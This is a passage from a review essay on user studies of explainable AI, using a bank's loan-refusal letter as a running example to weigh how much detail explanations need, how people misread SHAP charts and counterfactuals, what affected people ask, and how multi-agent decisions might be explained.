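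Ratings also disagree between studies. Liedeker and colleagues' participants found ordinary counterfactuals slightly easier to understand than plain reasons. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), which also used loans, people reported understanding counterfactuals less well than explanations based on features. Newer studies still rely on such ratings. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) showed 128 people charts with added text written by a language model. When asked whether this had changed their view of the AI, 62.5% described better understanding, more trust or both, but these answers cannot show whether they understood correctly.

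### Where the results agree and clash

| Study | Year and sample | What varied | Tested understanding | Ratings or reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulesza and colleagues | 2013, 17 people | Faithfulness and completeness | Best when both were high, poor when both were medium | Least trust in the explanations when faithfulness was low |
| Narayanan and colleagues | 2018, 600 recruits | Lines, defined terms, repetition | Accuracy almost unchanged, 3 to 4 seconds more per line | Satisfaction fell with length |
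| Cheng and colleagues | 2019, 199 people | Inner workings, interaction | From 4.6 to 7.5 of 12 with both | Rose only with interaction |
| *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* | 2024, 205 people | Meaning added to exact figures | Slightly better judgements (partial eta squared 0.04) | – |
| Liedeker and colleagues | 2024, 280 people | One to three features | Not tested | Understandability highest at two, sufficiency of detail at three |
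| Kalff and Simbeck | 2025, 410 HR managers | General ranking criteria added | Down by about 0.5 of 5 | Up by 0.26 on a five-point scale |
| Waterschoot and colleagues | 2025, 271 people | A sentence, or a sentence and a chart | No effect | No effect |
| Röber and colleagues | 2026, 236 people | Single values or ranges | No effect on predicting the AI | More reliance on the AI with ranges than without explanations |
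| Müller and Klausing | 2026, 59 people | Irrelevant background matched or varied | Not tested | 55.0 against 53.6 of 100, not significant |
| Xuan and colleagues | 2026, 316 people | Chatbot added | From 49% to 76% (SHAP), 40% to 72% (ICE) | No significant change in ease of understanding |

The results differ most on whether general information about how a model works is helpful. It seemed to help Kulesza and colleagues' participants and clearly helped Cheng and colleagues', but it hurt the HR managers in Kalff and Simbeck's study. Differences between the tests probably explain much of this. Kulesza and Cheng and their colleagues asked how the system behaves, which a flowchart or a chart of weights helps to answer. Kalff and Simbeck asked what one could conclude from a particular screen, and a general description of the model may only distract from that. Kulesza and colleagues' participants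 also had much longer with their explanations, in sessions of up to two hours with a researcher beside them.

There is limited evidence that prior knowledge changes how explanations affect understanding. The ranking criteria lowered the scores of managers at every level of AI knowledge, and Cheng and colleagues found no sign that the benefit of their explanations depended on education or technical skill. The main evidence that prior knowledge matters is the HR managers' large gain from the list of features, but their starting score was suspiciously low.

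The disagreement over counterfactuals may be due to the task. People in several of these experiments had to judge whether a decision or prediction was right. A counterfactual describes what would have led to a different result, which doesn't directly address that question. None of these experiments put people in the position of a refused applicant who wants to know what to change.

Explanations often affect ratings and test scores differently. The ranking criteria raised ratings but lowered scores, and the admissions chart raised scores but not ratings, so a bank that only surveyed its customers could overestimate or underestimate how well they understand an explanation. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a review of user studies that attributes their inconsistent results mainly to differences in how researchers measure success.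 The 2025 paper also describes an experiment in which moderately detailed explanations increased trust when a decision went against people's expectations, but had little effect otherwise. If the same is true of loans, detail matters most when a bank refuses an application.

These experiments don't support any numerical rule of thumb for how much detail to give. The limit of about seven items in working memory, which Wachter and colleagues invoked, doesn't show up as a threshold in any of them. People checked ten lines of rules almost as accurately as two, though only with the rules in front of them. Cheng and colleagues' participants learned something useful about an algorithm with fifteen attributes when they could experiment with it. The figure of two features is an average of ratings, and the one experiment that deliberately tested a medium level of detail found that this level worked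 badly.

A single factor may be too few, since participants in Liedeker and colleagues' study rated that as enough detail only about a third of the time. A reasonable first draft of the bank's letter would give two or three factors, explain what each means in a sentence, and offer the applicant a way to try other figures or ask questions. The bank would then have to test the letter on its own customers, using questions with right and wrong answers as well as ratings.

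## Experiments on how people read and misread explanations

A letter with a sensible amount of detail can still mislead the applicant about the model. The explanation may be unfaithful, or she may read too much into a faithful one. Researchers have tested both possibilities.

### How faithful an explanation has to be

Baer and colleagues designed their jagged-curve experiment mainly to test whether faithfulness matters to readers. Each curve had 200 points, and a peak or valley spanning 30 of them determined its class. They shifted the colouring sideways so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right stretch, and each participant saw only one of these levels. The rest of the curve rose and fell at random, with peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the colouring to find the right place, though even perfect colouring only showed them where to look.

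| Colouring on target | Correct predictions | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give correct predictions 50% of the time. Accuracy fell significantly between 85% and 70% but hardly changed below 70%, where the researchers could rule out a further drop of ten points or more. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, since the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about two.

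Few of the people who saw perfect colouring scored near their average of 69%. Some predicted very well, while others did little better than guessing. With worse colouring, hardly anyone predicted very well, and nobody in the two lowest groups got more than 15 of the 20 curves right. It is unclear why so many people did poorly with perfect colouring. Across the whole experiment, 23 participants described only the colours when the researchers asked what pattern the AI used, so some people may never have looked properly at the curve underneath.

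The results suggest that, below some threshold, making an explanation more faithful doesn't help readers. But nobody knows where that threshold would be for a bank's SHAP chart, which has no obvious equivalent of "70% on target". Every group saw some colouring, so the experiment can't show whether bad colouring is worse than none.

### Conclusions the explanation doesn't support

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, removed the problem of unfaithful explanations by using two models simple enough to explain exactly. One was a small decision tree and the other was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. The 200 participants, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, saw explanations of predictions about people's risk of chronic disease. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

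- a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall
- a map of how one person's prediction changed as two features varied
- a counterfactual
- the model itself, as a tree or an equation

After each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The first concerned information in the explanation, and the second concerned information it lacked, so the right answer to the second was "cannot infer". For the bar chart, for example, the second statement was that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The bars showed how much the model relied on these features, but not whether they raised or lowered the prediction.

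On the first kind of statement, 85% of people were right about the map, 68% about the bar chart, 53% about the counterfactual and 50% about the model itself. On the second kind, where guessing would give 33%, they did best with counterfactuals, at 39%. The study's regression implies only about 20% to 27% for the other three. So the map and the bar chart, which people understood best, were also among the most misleading.

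This pattern holds for kinds of explanation but not for individual readers. People who scored higher on the first kind of statement did neither significantly better nor worse on the second. The comparison covers only four kinds of explanation, and some of the false conclusions may have been more tempting than others. Participants could also have used what they already knew, since most people have heard that a high body mass index is unhealthy. A loan applicant would likewise use what she already knew about debt. She would often be right about the model, but wrong to think that the bank's chart had confirmed it.

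People's confidence was not a reliable sign of these errors. Those who correctly judged the information in an explanation were more confident than those who got it wrong. But when the information was missing, those who got it wrong were more confident, significantly so for the bar chart and the model itself. People did not seem to choose "cannot infer" just because they felt unsure, since the least confident participants chose it 1.95 times out of eight, hardly more than the average of 1.88.

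Xuan and colleagues relate their findings to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to believe they understand something in far more depth than they do. Many people feel they know how a zip works until they have to explain it. Xuan and colleagues report that Chromik and colleagues (2021) observed this illusion among people reading feature attributions. Readers drew conclusions about the whole model from explanations of single decisions and overestimated how much they had learned. For example, an applicant whose chart shows debts as the largest factor might assume that debts matter most for everyone.

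### A negative number that doesn't mean "increase this"

In their 2026 interviews, Xuan and colleagues showed nine people explanations of why a man called Alex had received a score of 31 when he asked for a higher credit limit, and asked them to explain how they reached their conclusions. All nine had applied for a credit card before, and none had formal training in machine learning. One interviewee noticed three negative numbers in the SHAP chart and reasoned that these features "contributed negatively, so their values were low and we need to increase them". Four of the nine used a feature's contribution in this way to work out what would happen if the feature's value rose.

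The interviewee wrongly assumed that a negative contribution means the value is low, and that a low value should always be raised. Common sense would stop most people from making these mistakes about debts, because they wouldn't expect borrowing more to help them get a loan. Common sense is less help with a feature such as the number of credit accounts.

Suppose the applicant has two accounts, and her chart shows −0.02 for them. Equal numbers of the bank's customers have one, two, three and four accounts, and the model adds points for accounts separately from everything else. Here are two models that the bank might be using:

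| Credit accounts | Points in the first model | Points in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 2 (the applicant) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The average is 0.04 points in both models, so the SHAP value for her accounts is 0.02 − 0.04 = −0.02 in both. If she opens a third account, her score rises by 0.02 under the first model and falls by 0.01 under the second. Although she has fewer accounts than the average customer, she would score higher under the second model with only one account.

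People misread the other explanations in similar ways. Seven interviewees assumed that the features in a counterfactual had mattered most to the original score. All nine treated the steepness or shape of an ICE curve as a measure of the feature's importance, and assumed that Alex's curves would also apply to other applicants. They generally read what was on the page correctly, but made plausible wrong guesses about how the explanation worked, and nothing there contradicted those guesses.

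### Correcting the misreading

People still made these guesses when Xuan and colleagues put all three explanations on one screen, because they tended to choose a favourite and use the others to confirm what they already believed. One interviewee saw that Alex's number of loans was at the peak of its ICE curve and concluded that it had helped his score. The counterfactual didn't change the number of loans, and the interviewee took this as further evidence. Giving people a chatbot that fetched the right explanation for each question didn't reliably help either. One person read about feature importance and still believed that the features in the counterfactual were the important ones.

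The researchers then drew on studies of how students give up misconceptions, which suggest that a teacher should identify the false belief and explain why it is wrong, as well as give the right answer. The improved chatbot therefore told people why the chart they were looking at couldn't answer their question before showing them one that could. In the experiment with 316 people, a simpler version explained only why the first chart couldn't answer the question. Nobody could use a chatbot during the test.

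The table shows how often people recognised that an explanation couldn't answer a test question.

| Help before the test | SHAP chart | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explained the chart's limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also showed another explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

With the chatbots, people improved both on the questions that the chart could answer and on those it could not. If they had merely learned to answer "cannot tell" more often, they should have done worse on the answerable questions. Even with the better chatbot, people missed more than a third of the unanswerable ones.

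People often have the chance to misread an explanation. A language model sorted the questions that people typed to the chatbots and classified about 77% as concerning information that wasn't in the explanation they were looking at. With SHAP charts, the most common of these questions was what the person could do to get a better score.

Telling people about a chart's limits can also make them like it less. People who learned only about the SHAP chart's limits understood it better than people who had no chatbot, but rated it as less detailed. If a bank added such caveats to its letters, its satisfaction scores might fall.

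### How people use the numbers to predict a decision

Forward simulation shows whether people can predict a model's decisions, but not how they do it. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, asked 20 students to think aloud as they predicted an AI's decisions, such as whether it would classify a wine as high or low quality. Each case had five attributes. In some sessions, students saw bars showing the size and direction of each attribute's contribution, as in a SHAP chart. In others, the bars showed importance without direction and left out anything that counted against the prediction.

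When the bars had directions, all the students added them up, often considering only the largest. Without directions, the students' methods varied. Some remembered earlier wines with similar values for the most important attributes, and some guessed each bar's direction from memory before adding them up. Others looked for patterns in the bars and ignored the wine's attribute values, which can't work reliably because the meaning of a bar depends on the attribute's value. A few got confused and stopped using the explanation.

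The researchers turned these strategies into computer simulations of human memory and checked which one best matched each of 335 online participants' answers. When the bars showed no direction, a strategy that ignored the explanation was the best match in 22% to 35% of sessions, depending on the dataset. Random guessing was the best match for 14.2% of participants. This evidence is indirect because nobody asked these participants how they were thinking. For people who saw bars with directions, two standard machine learning programs matched the answers better than the simulations did, by one of the paper's two measures of fit.

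People who can see directed bars can add them up to get the model's answer, so a participant could predict every wine correctly without learning how the model treats alcohol or acidity. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem because their colouring didn't show the class. In *CoAX*, the rounds without bars are more informative. People who had practised with explanations generally did better in these rounds than people who had never seen any, apparently because they had learned something about the model itself. A refused applicant who wonders about her neighbour is in the same position as the people in these rounds, because she has no chart for him. But when the researchers took away directed bars, only 32% to 65% of people, depending on the dataset, kept using the adding strategy that had worked best.

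### Explanations in words

Language models can turn a chart into ordinary sentences, which people tend to like. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, 128 people rated their understanding of seven AI systems at 3.61 out of 5 when they saw only charts, and at 3.96 when they also had text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Their trust in the predictions rose from 3.76 to 4.01. These two ratings were the main measures, so the experiment shows an increase in perceived rather than actual understanding.

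Even the increase in trust is hard to interpret. The researchers had told the language model to support the idea of people and AI working together, and to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy. In one resulting text, participants read that heatmaps had helped factory inspectors find 93% of defects instead of 82%. People may have trusted the AI more because the text promoted it, whether or not they understood the chart any better.

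*Conversational Explanations* measured both kinds of understanding. Before and after talking to a chatbot or studying alone, participants rated their own understanding on a seven-point scale and tried to pick the most accurate image classifier. One chatbot was LLaVA-1.5, a general model that can read images, and the other was a version that the researchers had trained to discuss explanations. These are the average changes across four explanation methods:

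| Activity | Correct choices of classifier | Self-rated understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Studying alone | +2 points | −0.05 |
| General chatbot | +8 points | +0.8 |
| Specially trained chatbot | +21 points | +1.3 |

Self-rated understanding and correct choices both rose, but not in proportion. The general chatbot produced about 60% of the trained chatbot's gain in self-rated understanding, but less than 40% of its gain in correct choices. People felt much better informed after talking to the general chatbot, even though it often made mistakes. Three annotators checked 30 answers from each chatbot and judged about 72% of the general chatbot's answers factually correct, compared with 83% for the trained one. Current models are far more capable than LLaVA-1.5 and probably make fewer factual errors. The experiment was small, with only five people for each combination of chatbot and explanation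 method.

A written explanation can improve understanding without improving decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which Martens, Hinns and colleagues used language models to turn SHAP charts into short stories. People tended to do much better on tests of how well they understood the AI's reasoning, but they agreed with the AI no more often than before.

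Marusich and colleagues' own experiment measured only decisions. They showed 320 people GPT-4o's predictions of whether someone had a high income or would pass a course. Some participants saw the prediction alone, while others also got a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than without one, but no type of explanation made their decisions more accurate. This seems to be partly because they also followed the AI more when it was wrong. A fluent letter could similarly persuade an applicant to accept a mistaken refusal, though the experiment didn't test this.

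### From paid volunteers to refused applicants

Artificial tasks give researchers exact control and prevent participants from relying on what they already know. Baer and colleagues argue that explanations are unlikely to improve decisions in practice if they don't help people predict an AI even under these conditions. This seems a little too pessimistic for loans, because applicants know a good deal about money and may use that knowledge to fill some of the gaps in an explanation correctly. They may also fill them wrongly, as could happen with the credit accounts, and an experiment with meaningless curves can't show which happens more often.

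The volunteers probably find explanations easier than bank customers would. Everyone in Baer and colleagues' experiment had a degree, and the 2024 study of disease predictions found that more educated people understood explanations better. Of that study's 200 participants, 75 had already taken part in research on AI explanations. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, 59% said they used explanation tools at least weekly, which is not typical of loan applicants. *CoAX* excluded 165 people who failed a comprehension test, about a third of those who took it. But volunteers lose nothing if they misunderstand, so the 14% who seemed to answer *CoAX* at random might have tried harder if their own loan had been at stake.

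Comparisons between groups are therefore more likely to carry over to real applicants than the percentages are. A bank's customers would probably misread charts less often if the bank explained what the charts leave out, but the share who would notice the gap without help could well differ from 28.7%.

Most of these experiments also gave people practice that an applicant never gets. Even with perfect colouring, participants in Baer and colleagues' study didn't score clearly above guessing, on average, until the seventh practice round. A bank normally sends one explanation of one decision, and the applicant may not learn that she misread it until she has opened another account and the bank refuses her again.

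## Interviews and surveys of what affected people want to know

In most of the experiments so far, researchers decided in advance what people ought to understand, then tested them on it. In interviews and surveys, they instead ask people what they want to know or how an explanation makes them feel. The answers can reveal needs that no test would have covered, but they are a poor guide to whether people have understood, because people's ratings of their own understanding often disagree with their test scores.

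### What people ask when they can ask anything

Schmude and colleagues let their 24 interviewees choose the topics. Each person imagined voting in a small referendum on whether to adopt an automated system. Twelve considered an algorithm designed to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work from facts such as age, education and nationality. Austria's employment service had commissioned it but never put it into use. The other twelve considered a wristband that detects falls among older people and tracks their sleep and movement. The interviewees included job-seekers and retired people, as well as personnel counsellors and care workers, who would probably have to work with such systems.

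The interviewees had 15 minutes to ask whatever they liked, and another 15 with a printed list of questions that AI practitioners had asked in an earlier study. A researcher answered aloud. They asked 388 questions in total.

| Topic | Questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The system itself | 187 | Which facts does it consider? What mistakes does it make? |
| Its use in practice | 89 | Can you shower with the wristband? How can someone correct an error? |
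| Its purpose and introduction | 69 | Why does the agency want it? Who is responsible? |
| Its data | 43 | Where do the data come from? Are they safe? |

About two in five questions therefore concerned the system's use or purpose, which a SHAP chart or a counterfactual doesn't address. The share would probably have been higher without the printed list, since people asked many of their questions about the system, and most of those about data, only after reading it. But they asked most questions about which facts a system considers before reading the list, so lay people evidently think of that question unprompted. Nearly all of these earlier questions were about the employment algorithm.

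But nobody in these interviews had been refused anything. Only six questions were about how the system would handle a particular case, which is presumably what the loan applicant would ask about first.

A personnel counsellor asked what "regional labour market" meant in the employment algorithm. The researcher explained that it was meant to show how many jobs were available but was also a proxy for where a person lived, which the counsellor called "quite discriminatory". The counsellor could not have learned this from a bar chart with a bar labelled "regional labour market", however exact its numbers. The employment algorithm lost the vote six to five, with one abstention, while eleven of the twelve people who considered the wristband supported it.

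Eighteen questions were about why an institution wanted the system at all. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, suggest that people ask such questions because they see a decision system as embodying the intentions and values of the institution behind it, and so want to know why an outcome came about as well as how the system produced it. The bank's applicant might accept that her debts lowered her score and still want to know why the bank refuses everyone below 0.65. No post-hoc method can compute the answer, because the reason for the threshold isn't in the model.

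### What people mean by "high understanding"

After hearing the answers, two counsellors were more confident in their vote but did not feel that they understood more. A third reported understanding more but was no more confident.

One counsellor who rated their understanding as high could say what the employment algorithm was for and thought its basic classification made sense. The counsellor later gave a lower rating, having decided that the system was a good idea but "not ready yet". Others who rated their understanding as high talked about the job market in general or the effects of digitisation.

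Several interviewees felt that they were missing something but couldn't say what. Some blamed a lack of mathematics, and others said they would have to see the system in use. This is a serious problem for finding the right level of detail by asking people, because they can't request information they don't know exists.

Some preferred to rely on someone else's judgement. One job-seeker's first question was whether the researcher would have voted for the system. Schmude and colleagues warn that such reliance can make people too dependent on the person they trust, but also see it as a normal way to share the work of understanding. They suggest involving the civil society organisations that already advise people about money and legal matters. If a debt adviser could study the bank's full explanation, an applicant might need only the adviser's conclusion, so how much detail applicants need depends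 partly on who is helping them.

### Which explanations people prefer

Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) ran two surveys of American online workers for *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, using a method that marketing researchers use to compare products. Respondents repeatedly chose between two explanations that differed in format, length (three or six features) and how specific the features were. In the first survey, 216 people chose explanations for targeted advertisements and loan refusals. In the second, each of 960 people chose explanations for one kind of decision, the approval or refusal of either a laptop loan or a mortgage.

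From these choices, the researchers estimated how much each property added to an explanation's appeal. In the first survey's loan questions, six features scored +0.46 and three scored −0.46. The usual formula for turning such scores into choices is

$$P(\text{first option chosen})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_1-u_2)}}$$

where u₁ and u₂ are the total scores of the two options. With everything else equal, an average respondent would pick six features over three about 72% of the time. The second survey found the same preference, except that the difference wasn't significant for refused laptop loans.

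Counterfactual explanations did badly when the decision was an approval. The alternatives ranked the most important features, listing either only those that favoured the decision or those for and against it.

| Decision | Counterfactual | Ranking, one side | Ranking, both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop loan approved | −0.92 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Mortgage approved | −1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Laptop loan refused | −0.15 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
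| Loan refused (first survey) | 0.13 | −0.03 | −0.10 |

This makes sense, since a successful applicant learns from a counterfactual only what would have made the lender refuse her. But the survey doesn't show that refused applicants prefer counterfactuals, because none of the differences between formats after refusals was significant.

The preference for six features is evidence against keeping every explanation as short as possible. It doesn't show that people understand six features better than three, or that they would like ten. Respondents also chose on behalf of fictional customers, and Ramon and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes choose differently for others than for themselves. For loans, respondents preferred specific features to broad categories, and this preference was stronger among those who did better on a short test of reflective thinking.

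### Whether a decision feels fair

A bank's customer normally receives only one explanation, and having nothing to compare it with turns out to matter. *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) described three experiments on whether people considered automated decisions just. In the scenarios, a computer refused someone a loan or a promotion, raised a car insurance premium, moved a passenger off an overbooked flight or froze a bank account. One style of explanation listed the influence of each input, for example, and another gave statistics about how people in various demographic groups had fared.

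The style of explanation affected people's sense of justice mainly when they saw several styles. When each person saw only one, differences between the scenarios obscured any effect of the explanations. Ramon and colleagues always showed respondents two explanations side by side, so the preferences they found may be much stronger than those of a real customer, who gets only one.

Some of the people Binns and colleagues studied thought it arbitrary or undignified to judge someone by generalising from others. A more exact explanation of how the bank generalised wouldn't answer that objection and might make it stronger.

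Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, asked whether people felt they had enough information to judge an automated loan system. The explanations included a list of the relevant factors, the importance of each factor and counterfactuals, and some groups saw the same explanations as others plus additional ones. Both the amount of information and people's own estimates of how much they knew about AI significantly affected how adequately informed they felt. Those who felt better informed also tended to consider the system more trustworthy.

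The participants' comments are more useful for deciding what to put in a letter. Participants wanted recommendations they could act on and to know whether more of something, such as income, always helps or always hurts. They also wanted explanations to be consistent with one another and with what they expected. Popular methods have trouble providing some of this. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a SHAP value can fail to show whether more income would raise the score. Two runs of SHAP can also rank an applicant's reasons differently.

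Granting people's wish for explanations that match their expectations is riskier. If the model relies on an odd proxy, a faithful explanation will look wrong, and a bank that chose explanations by how sensible they seemed to customers would tend to discard it. What people say they want is therefore better evidence of which questions an explanation should address than of what the answers should look like. It also doesn't always predict what they will do. Binns and colleagues cite a study in which users of a news service said they wanted reasons for its recommendations but opened no more articles once they had them.

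How people feel about a decision also depends heavily on whether they got what they wanted. In an online experiment with 929 people, the psychologist Pfeuffer and co-authors varied the outcome and the level of transparency (low, balanced or high) in four scenarios where an AI allocated resources. A favourable outcome was the strongest predictor of whether people considered the system fair, trusted it and accepted it. A bank that surveyed approved and refused customers together could easily mistake their satisfaction at getting a loan for satisfaction with the explanation.

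### Legal experts reading the same kinds of explanation

Educated people with an interest in AI have these difficulties too. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed academics and practitioners who work on AI and law several kinds of explanation for an automated credit decision, including SHAP charts. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers interviewed six. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and thought they lacked information.

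Lay people in the other studies made similar complaints, but the experts were considering a different use for explanations, which was to help the customer exercise her rights, such as contesting the decision. Whether they thought an explanation complied with European data protection law depended closely on how far it would let her do this. On that basis, State and colleagues couldn't say that any of the methods complied. The experts also discussed the conflicting interests of the bank, which chooses the explanation, and the customer, who has to rely on it. Ramon and colleagues' respondents, by contrast, only had to say which of two explanations a customer would like better.

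If nine lawyers who study AI struggled with these explanations, a customer who has never seen a SHAP chart is unlikely to find grounds for a challenge in one. But nine people can't represent the legal profession, and lawyers with this specialty may be unusually demanding.

### Explanations that discourage appeals

Explanations can also make people less inclined to challenge a decision. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, reports the results on seven-point scales. People who got an explanation were more confident that the process was reliable than people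 who got none (4.22 against 2.82) and had more emotional trust (3.60 against 2.72). Intention to appeal was 5.26 among people who got no explanation, 4.46 among those who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it reached its recommendation.

The release's headline slightly overstates the result. If the scales run from 1 to 7, emotional trust stayed below the midpoint even with an explanation, and people still leaned towards appealing. Still, the direction of the effect is plausible. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, describes earlier experiments in which people considered AI judges less fair than human ones, but less so when the AI's decisions were easier to interpret or the parties got a hearing. Henning and Langenbach, in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, also found that giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer.

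The Dublin researchers attribute 61% to 72% of the gain in trust from explanations to people feeling respected. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says explanations signal that the court respects people's need to understand. But people can feel respected by an explanation they haven't understood. The two explanations contained different information and reduced the intention to appeal by similar amounts, which would make sense if receiving an explanation mattered more than its content. The release mentions no test of understanding, so it doesn't show whether people understood either explanation.

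Whether fewer appeals are good depends on which appeals people drop. Suppose a court makes 1,000 rulings, of which 100 are wrong, and half of the losing parties appeal. If every justified appeal succeeds, the court corrects 50 errors and hears 450 appeals that fail. Now suppose explanations reduce the appeal rate to 40% for everyone. The court hears 90 fewer unjustified appeals, which spares people money and worry, but ten more wrong rulings stand. An explanation that helped people recognise a wrong ruling could prevent unjustified appeals without leaving more errors uncorrected.

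A decision-maker that measures only acceptance has no reason to prefer that kind of explanation, and might gain more acceptance by giving less information. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research on automated job interviews suggesting that it might make sense to withhold some information from applicants to avoid negative reactions. Binns and colleagues worried in 2018 about explanations that make a decision seem more just by exploiting people's cognitive biases.

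Researchers have to measure appropriate trust to tell the two kinds of explanation apart, meaning that people trust a system when it is right and distrust it when it is wrong. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) measured this in two experiments on predictive policing. In the first, people reported more trust in the system with hybrid explanations, which combined formats, than with any other type. But neither the type of explanation nor the lack of one made a difference to any measure of appropriate trust in either experiment. The researchers suggest that participants may have overestimated how well they understood the AI's decisions, whichever explanation they saw.

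## Explaining systems made of several agents

Most of the explanations so far concerned a single model that turns one person's data into one output. A bank could instead split a loan decision among several agents, which are programs that each act on their own information and send one another messages. One agent might read the applicant's documents, another might check for fraud, and a third might decide on the loan after receiving their messages. In such a multi-agent system, the decision depends on how the agents interact as well as on what each one does.

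In such a system, the outcome can depend on the order in which the agents' messages arrive, as well as on the applicant's data. Say the fraud agent can't find her employer in the company register and sends a warning, while the document agent has a letter showing that the employer recently changed its name. If the document agent's message arrives first, the third agent disregards the warning and approves the loan, but if the warning arrives first, it refuses her immediately. Her data are the same either way, so no SHAP chart or other list of her features can explain the difference.

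No single agent could explain the refusal either, because the fraud agent never received the letter and the document agent never received the warning. Errors can also pass from one agent to the next. If the document agent misreads her income of €42,000 as €24,000, a SHAP chart of the third agent's calculation will correctly show that a low income counted against her, but not where the figure came from. The bank could try treating the messages and their order as extra inputs, but ten messages can arrive in 3,628,800 orders.

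### Diagrams of which task comes first

Some of the most exact work on this problem concerns teams of robots that learn by trial and error, a method called multi-agent reinforcement learning. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) begins with teams under central control, where a single policy (a rule for choosing actions) sets every robot's action based on the situation of the whole team. In its example, a drone and two ground vehicles have to rescue a victim, clear an obstacle and put out a fire. Six yes-or-no facts about each robot allow 262,144 combinations across the team. The trained team reached only 63 of them, but moved between these in 577 ways, still too many for anyone to take in.

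Their program therefore finds the team's most probable course of action and reports only who completes which task, and in what order. For example, it reports that the drone and one ground vehicle rescue the victim, the two ground vehicles clear the obstacle, and the drone puts out the fire. The program can also answer questions about particular actions. In a user study, people who saw these explanations answered questions about the robots significantly better and gave significantly higher ratings.

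A single sequence is no longer enough when each robot follows its own policy, detects only what is nearby and shares no clock with the others. For such teams, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use a Hasse diagram, which shows only which tasks must precede which. Suppose agent 1 does task A and then task C, while agent 2 does task B and then task C. C is a joint task that they complete together. The program builds the diagram from one agent's record at a time:

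1. From agent 1's record, it creates a node for A and a node for C, labels both with agent 1, and draws an arrow from A to C.
2. From agent 2's record, it creates a node for B. C already has a node, so the program adds agent 2 to its label and draws an arrow from B to C.
3. It deletes any arrow between two tasks that a longer route already connects. There are none here.

The result is

$$A\rightarrow C\leftarrow B$$

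A and B both come before C. No path along the arrows connects A and B, so agent 1 or agent 2 may have finished first, or both may have finished at the same time.

The program then turns diagrams from many simulated runs into sentences, using "must" for a fixed order and "may" for an open one. The answer to "When do agents 1 and 2 do C?" is that A and B must be complete. The answer to "What happens after A?" is that C follows and B may too. The answer to "When does agent 1 do A?" includes that B may need to be complete.

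A lay reader could easily take that last answer to mean that B might be required for A, when the records only leave open which came first. "Must" is also stronger than the evidence, since the program infers it from the order of events in simulated runs. If agent 1 always happened to do A before C, the explanation would present A as necessary even if C could succeed without it.

Each diagram is small but explains only one run. For nine robots with seven tasks, a typical diagram had eight nodes and about eight arrows, but 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams. The sentences can also become very long. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the robots worked so independently that an explanation of when they do a task contained 153 conditions, all worded with "may".

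Boggess and colleagues tested the summaries on 20 people and the sentences on 21 others, all recruited through university mailing lists, with average ages of about 23 and 24. Everyone in the summary study used both the new summaries and an older format with a separate flowchart for each robot. They answered questions such as whether one task must always come before another, and on average got 4.25 out of 6 right with the new summaries, compared with 3.1 with the flowcharts. The new summaries showed them a table of who did what and a list of ordering rules taken from the Hasse diagrams, but not the diagrams themselves. So the result supports giving people this information, though not necessarily as a diagram.

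Of seven ratings in that study, including understanding and amount of detail, only completeness was significantly higher for the new summaries. Again, participants gave better answers without reporting a matching rise in understanding, even though they had learned their scores before giving ratings.

In the second study, people predicted what the robots would do, using either the new sentences with "must" and "may" or older explanations that merged each robot's separate conditions and left out the uncertain ones. They did significantly better with the new sentences on all three kinds of question (when, why not and what next). The average gains were 2.2 to 3.0 times the standard deviation of the individual gains, a very large effect. Part of the improvement arose because the older explanations lacked information needed to answer the questions. Still, people used the "may" conditions without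 taking longer to answer, and rated the new sentences higher on all seven measures. Explanations can apparently include uncertain conditions without confusing readers, though the study only tested young people with university connections, on examples with four robots and four tasks.

### Records of what an agent did

Many newer agents are language models that work in steps. The model calls a tool, such as a web search or a database, reads the result and chooses what to do next. An execution trace is the recorded sequence of the model's messages, tool calls and actions. A trace of the bank's system could show that the document agent sent the figure of €24,000 and that the third agent then used it.

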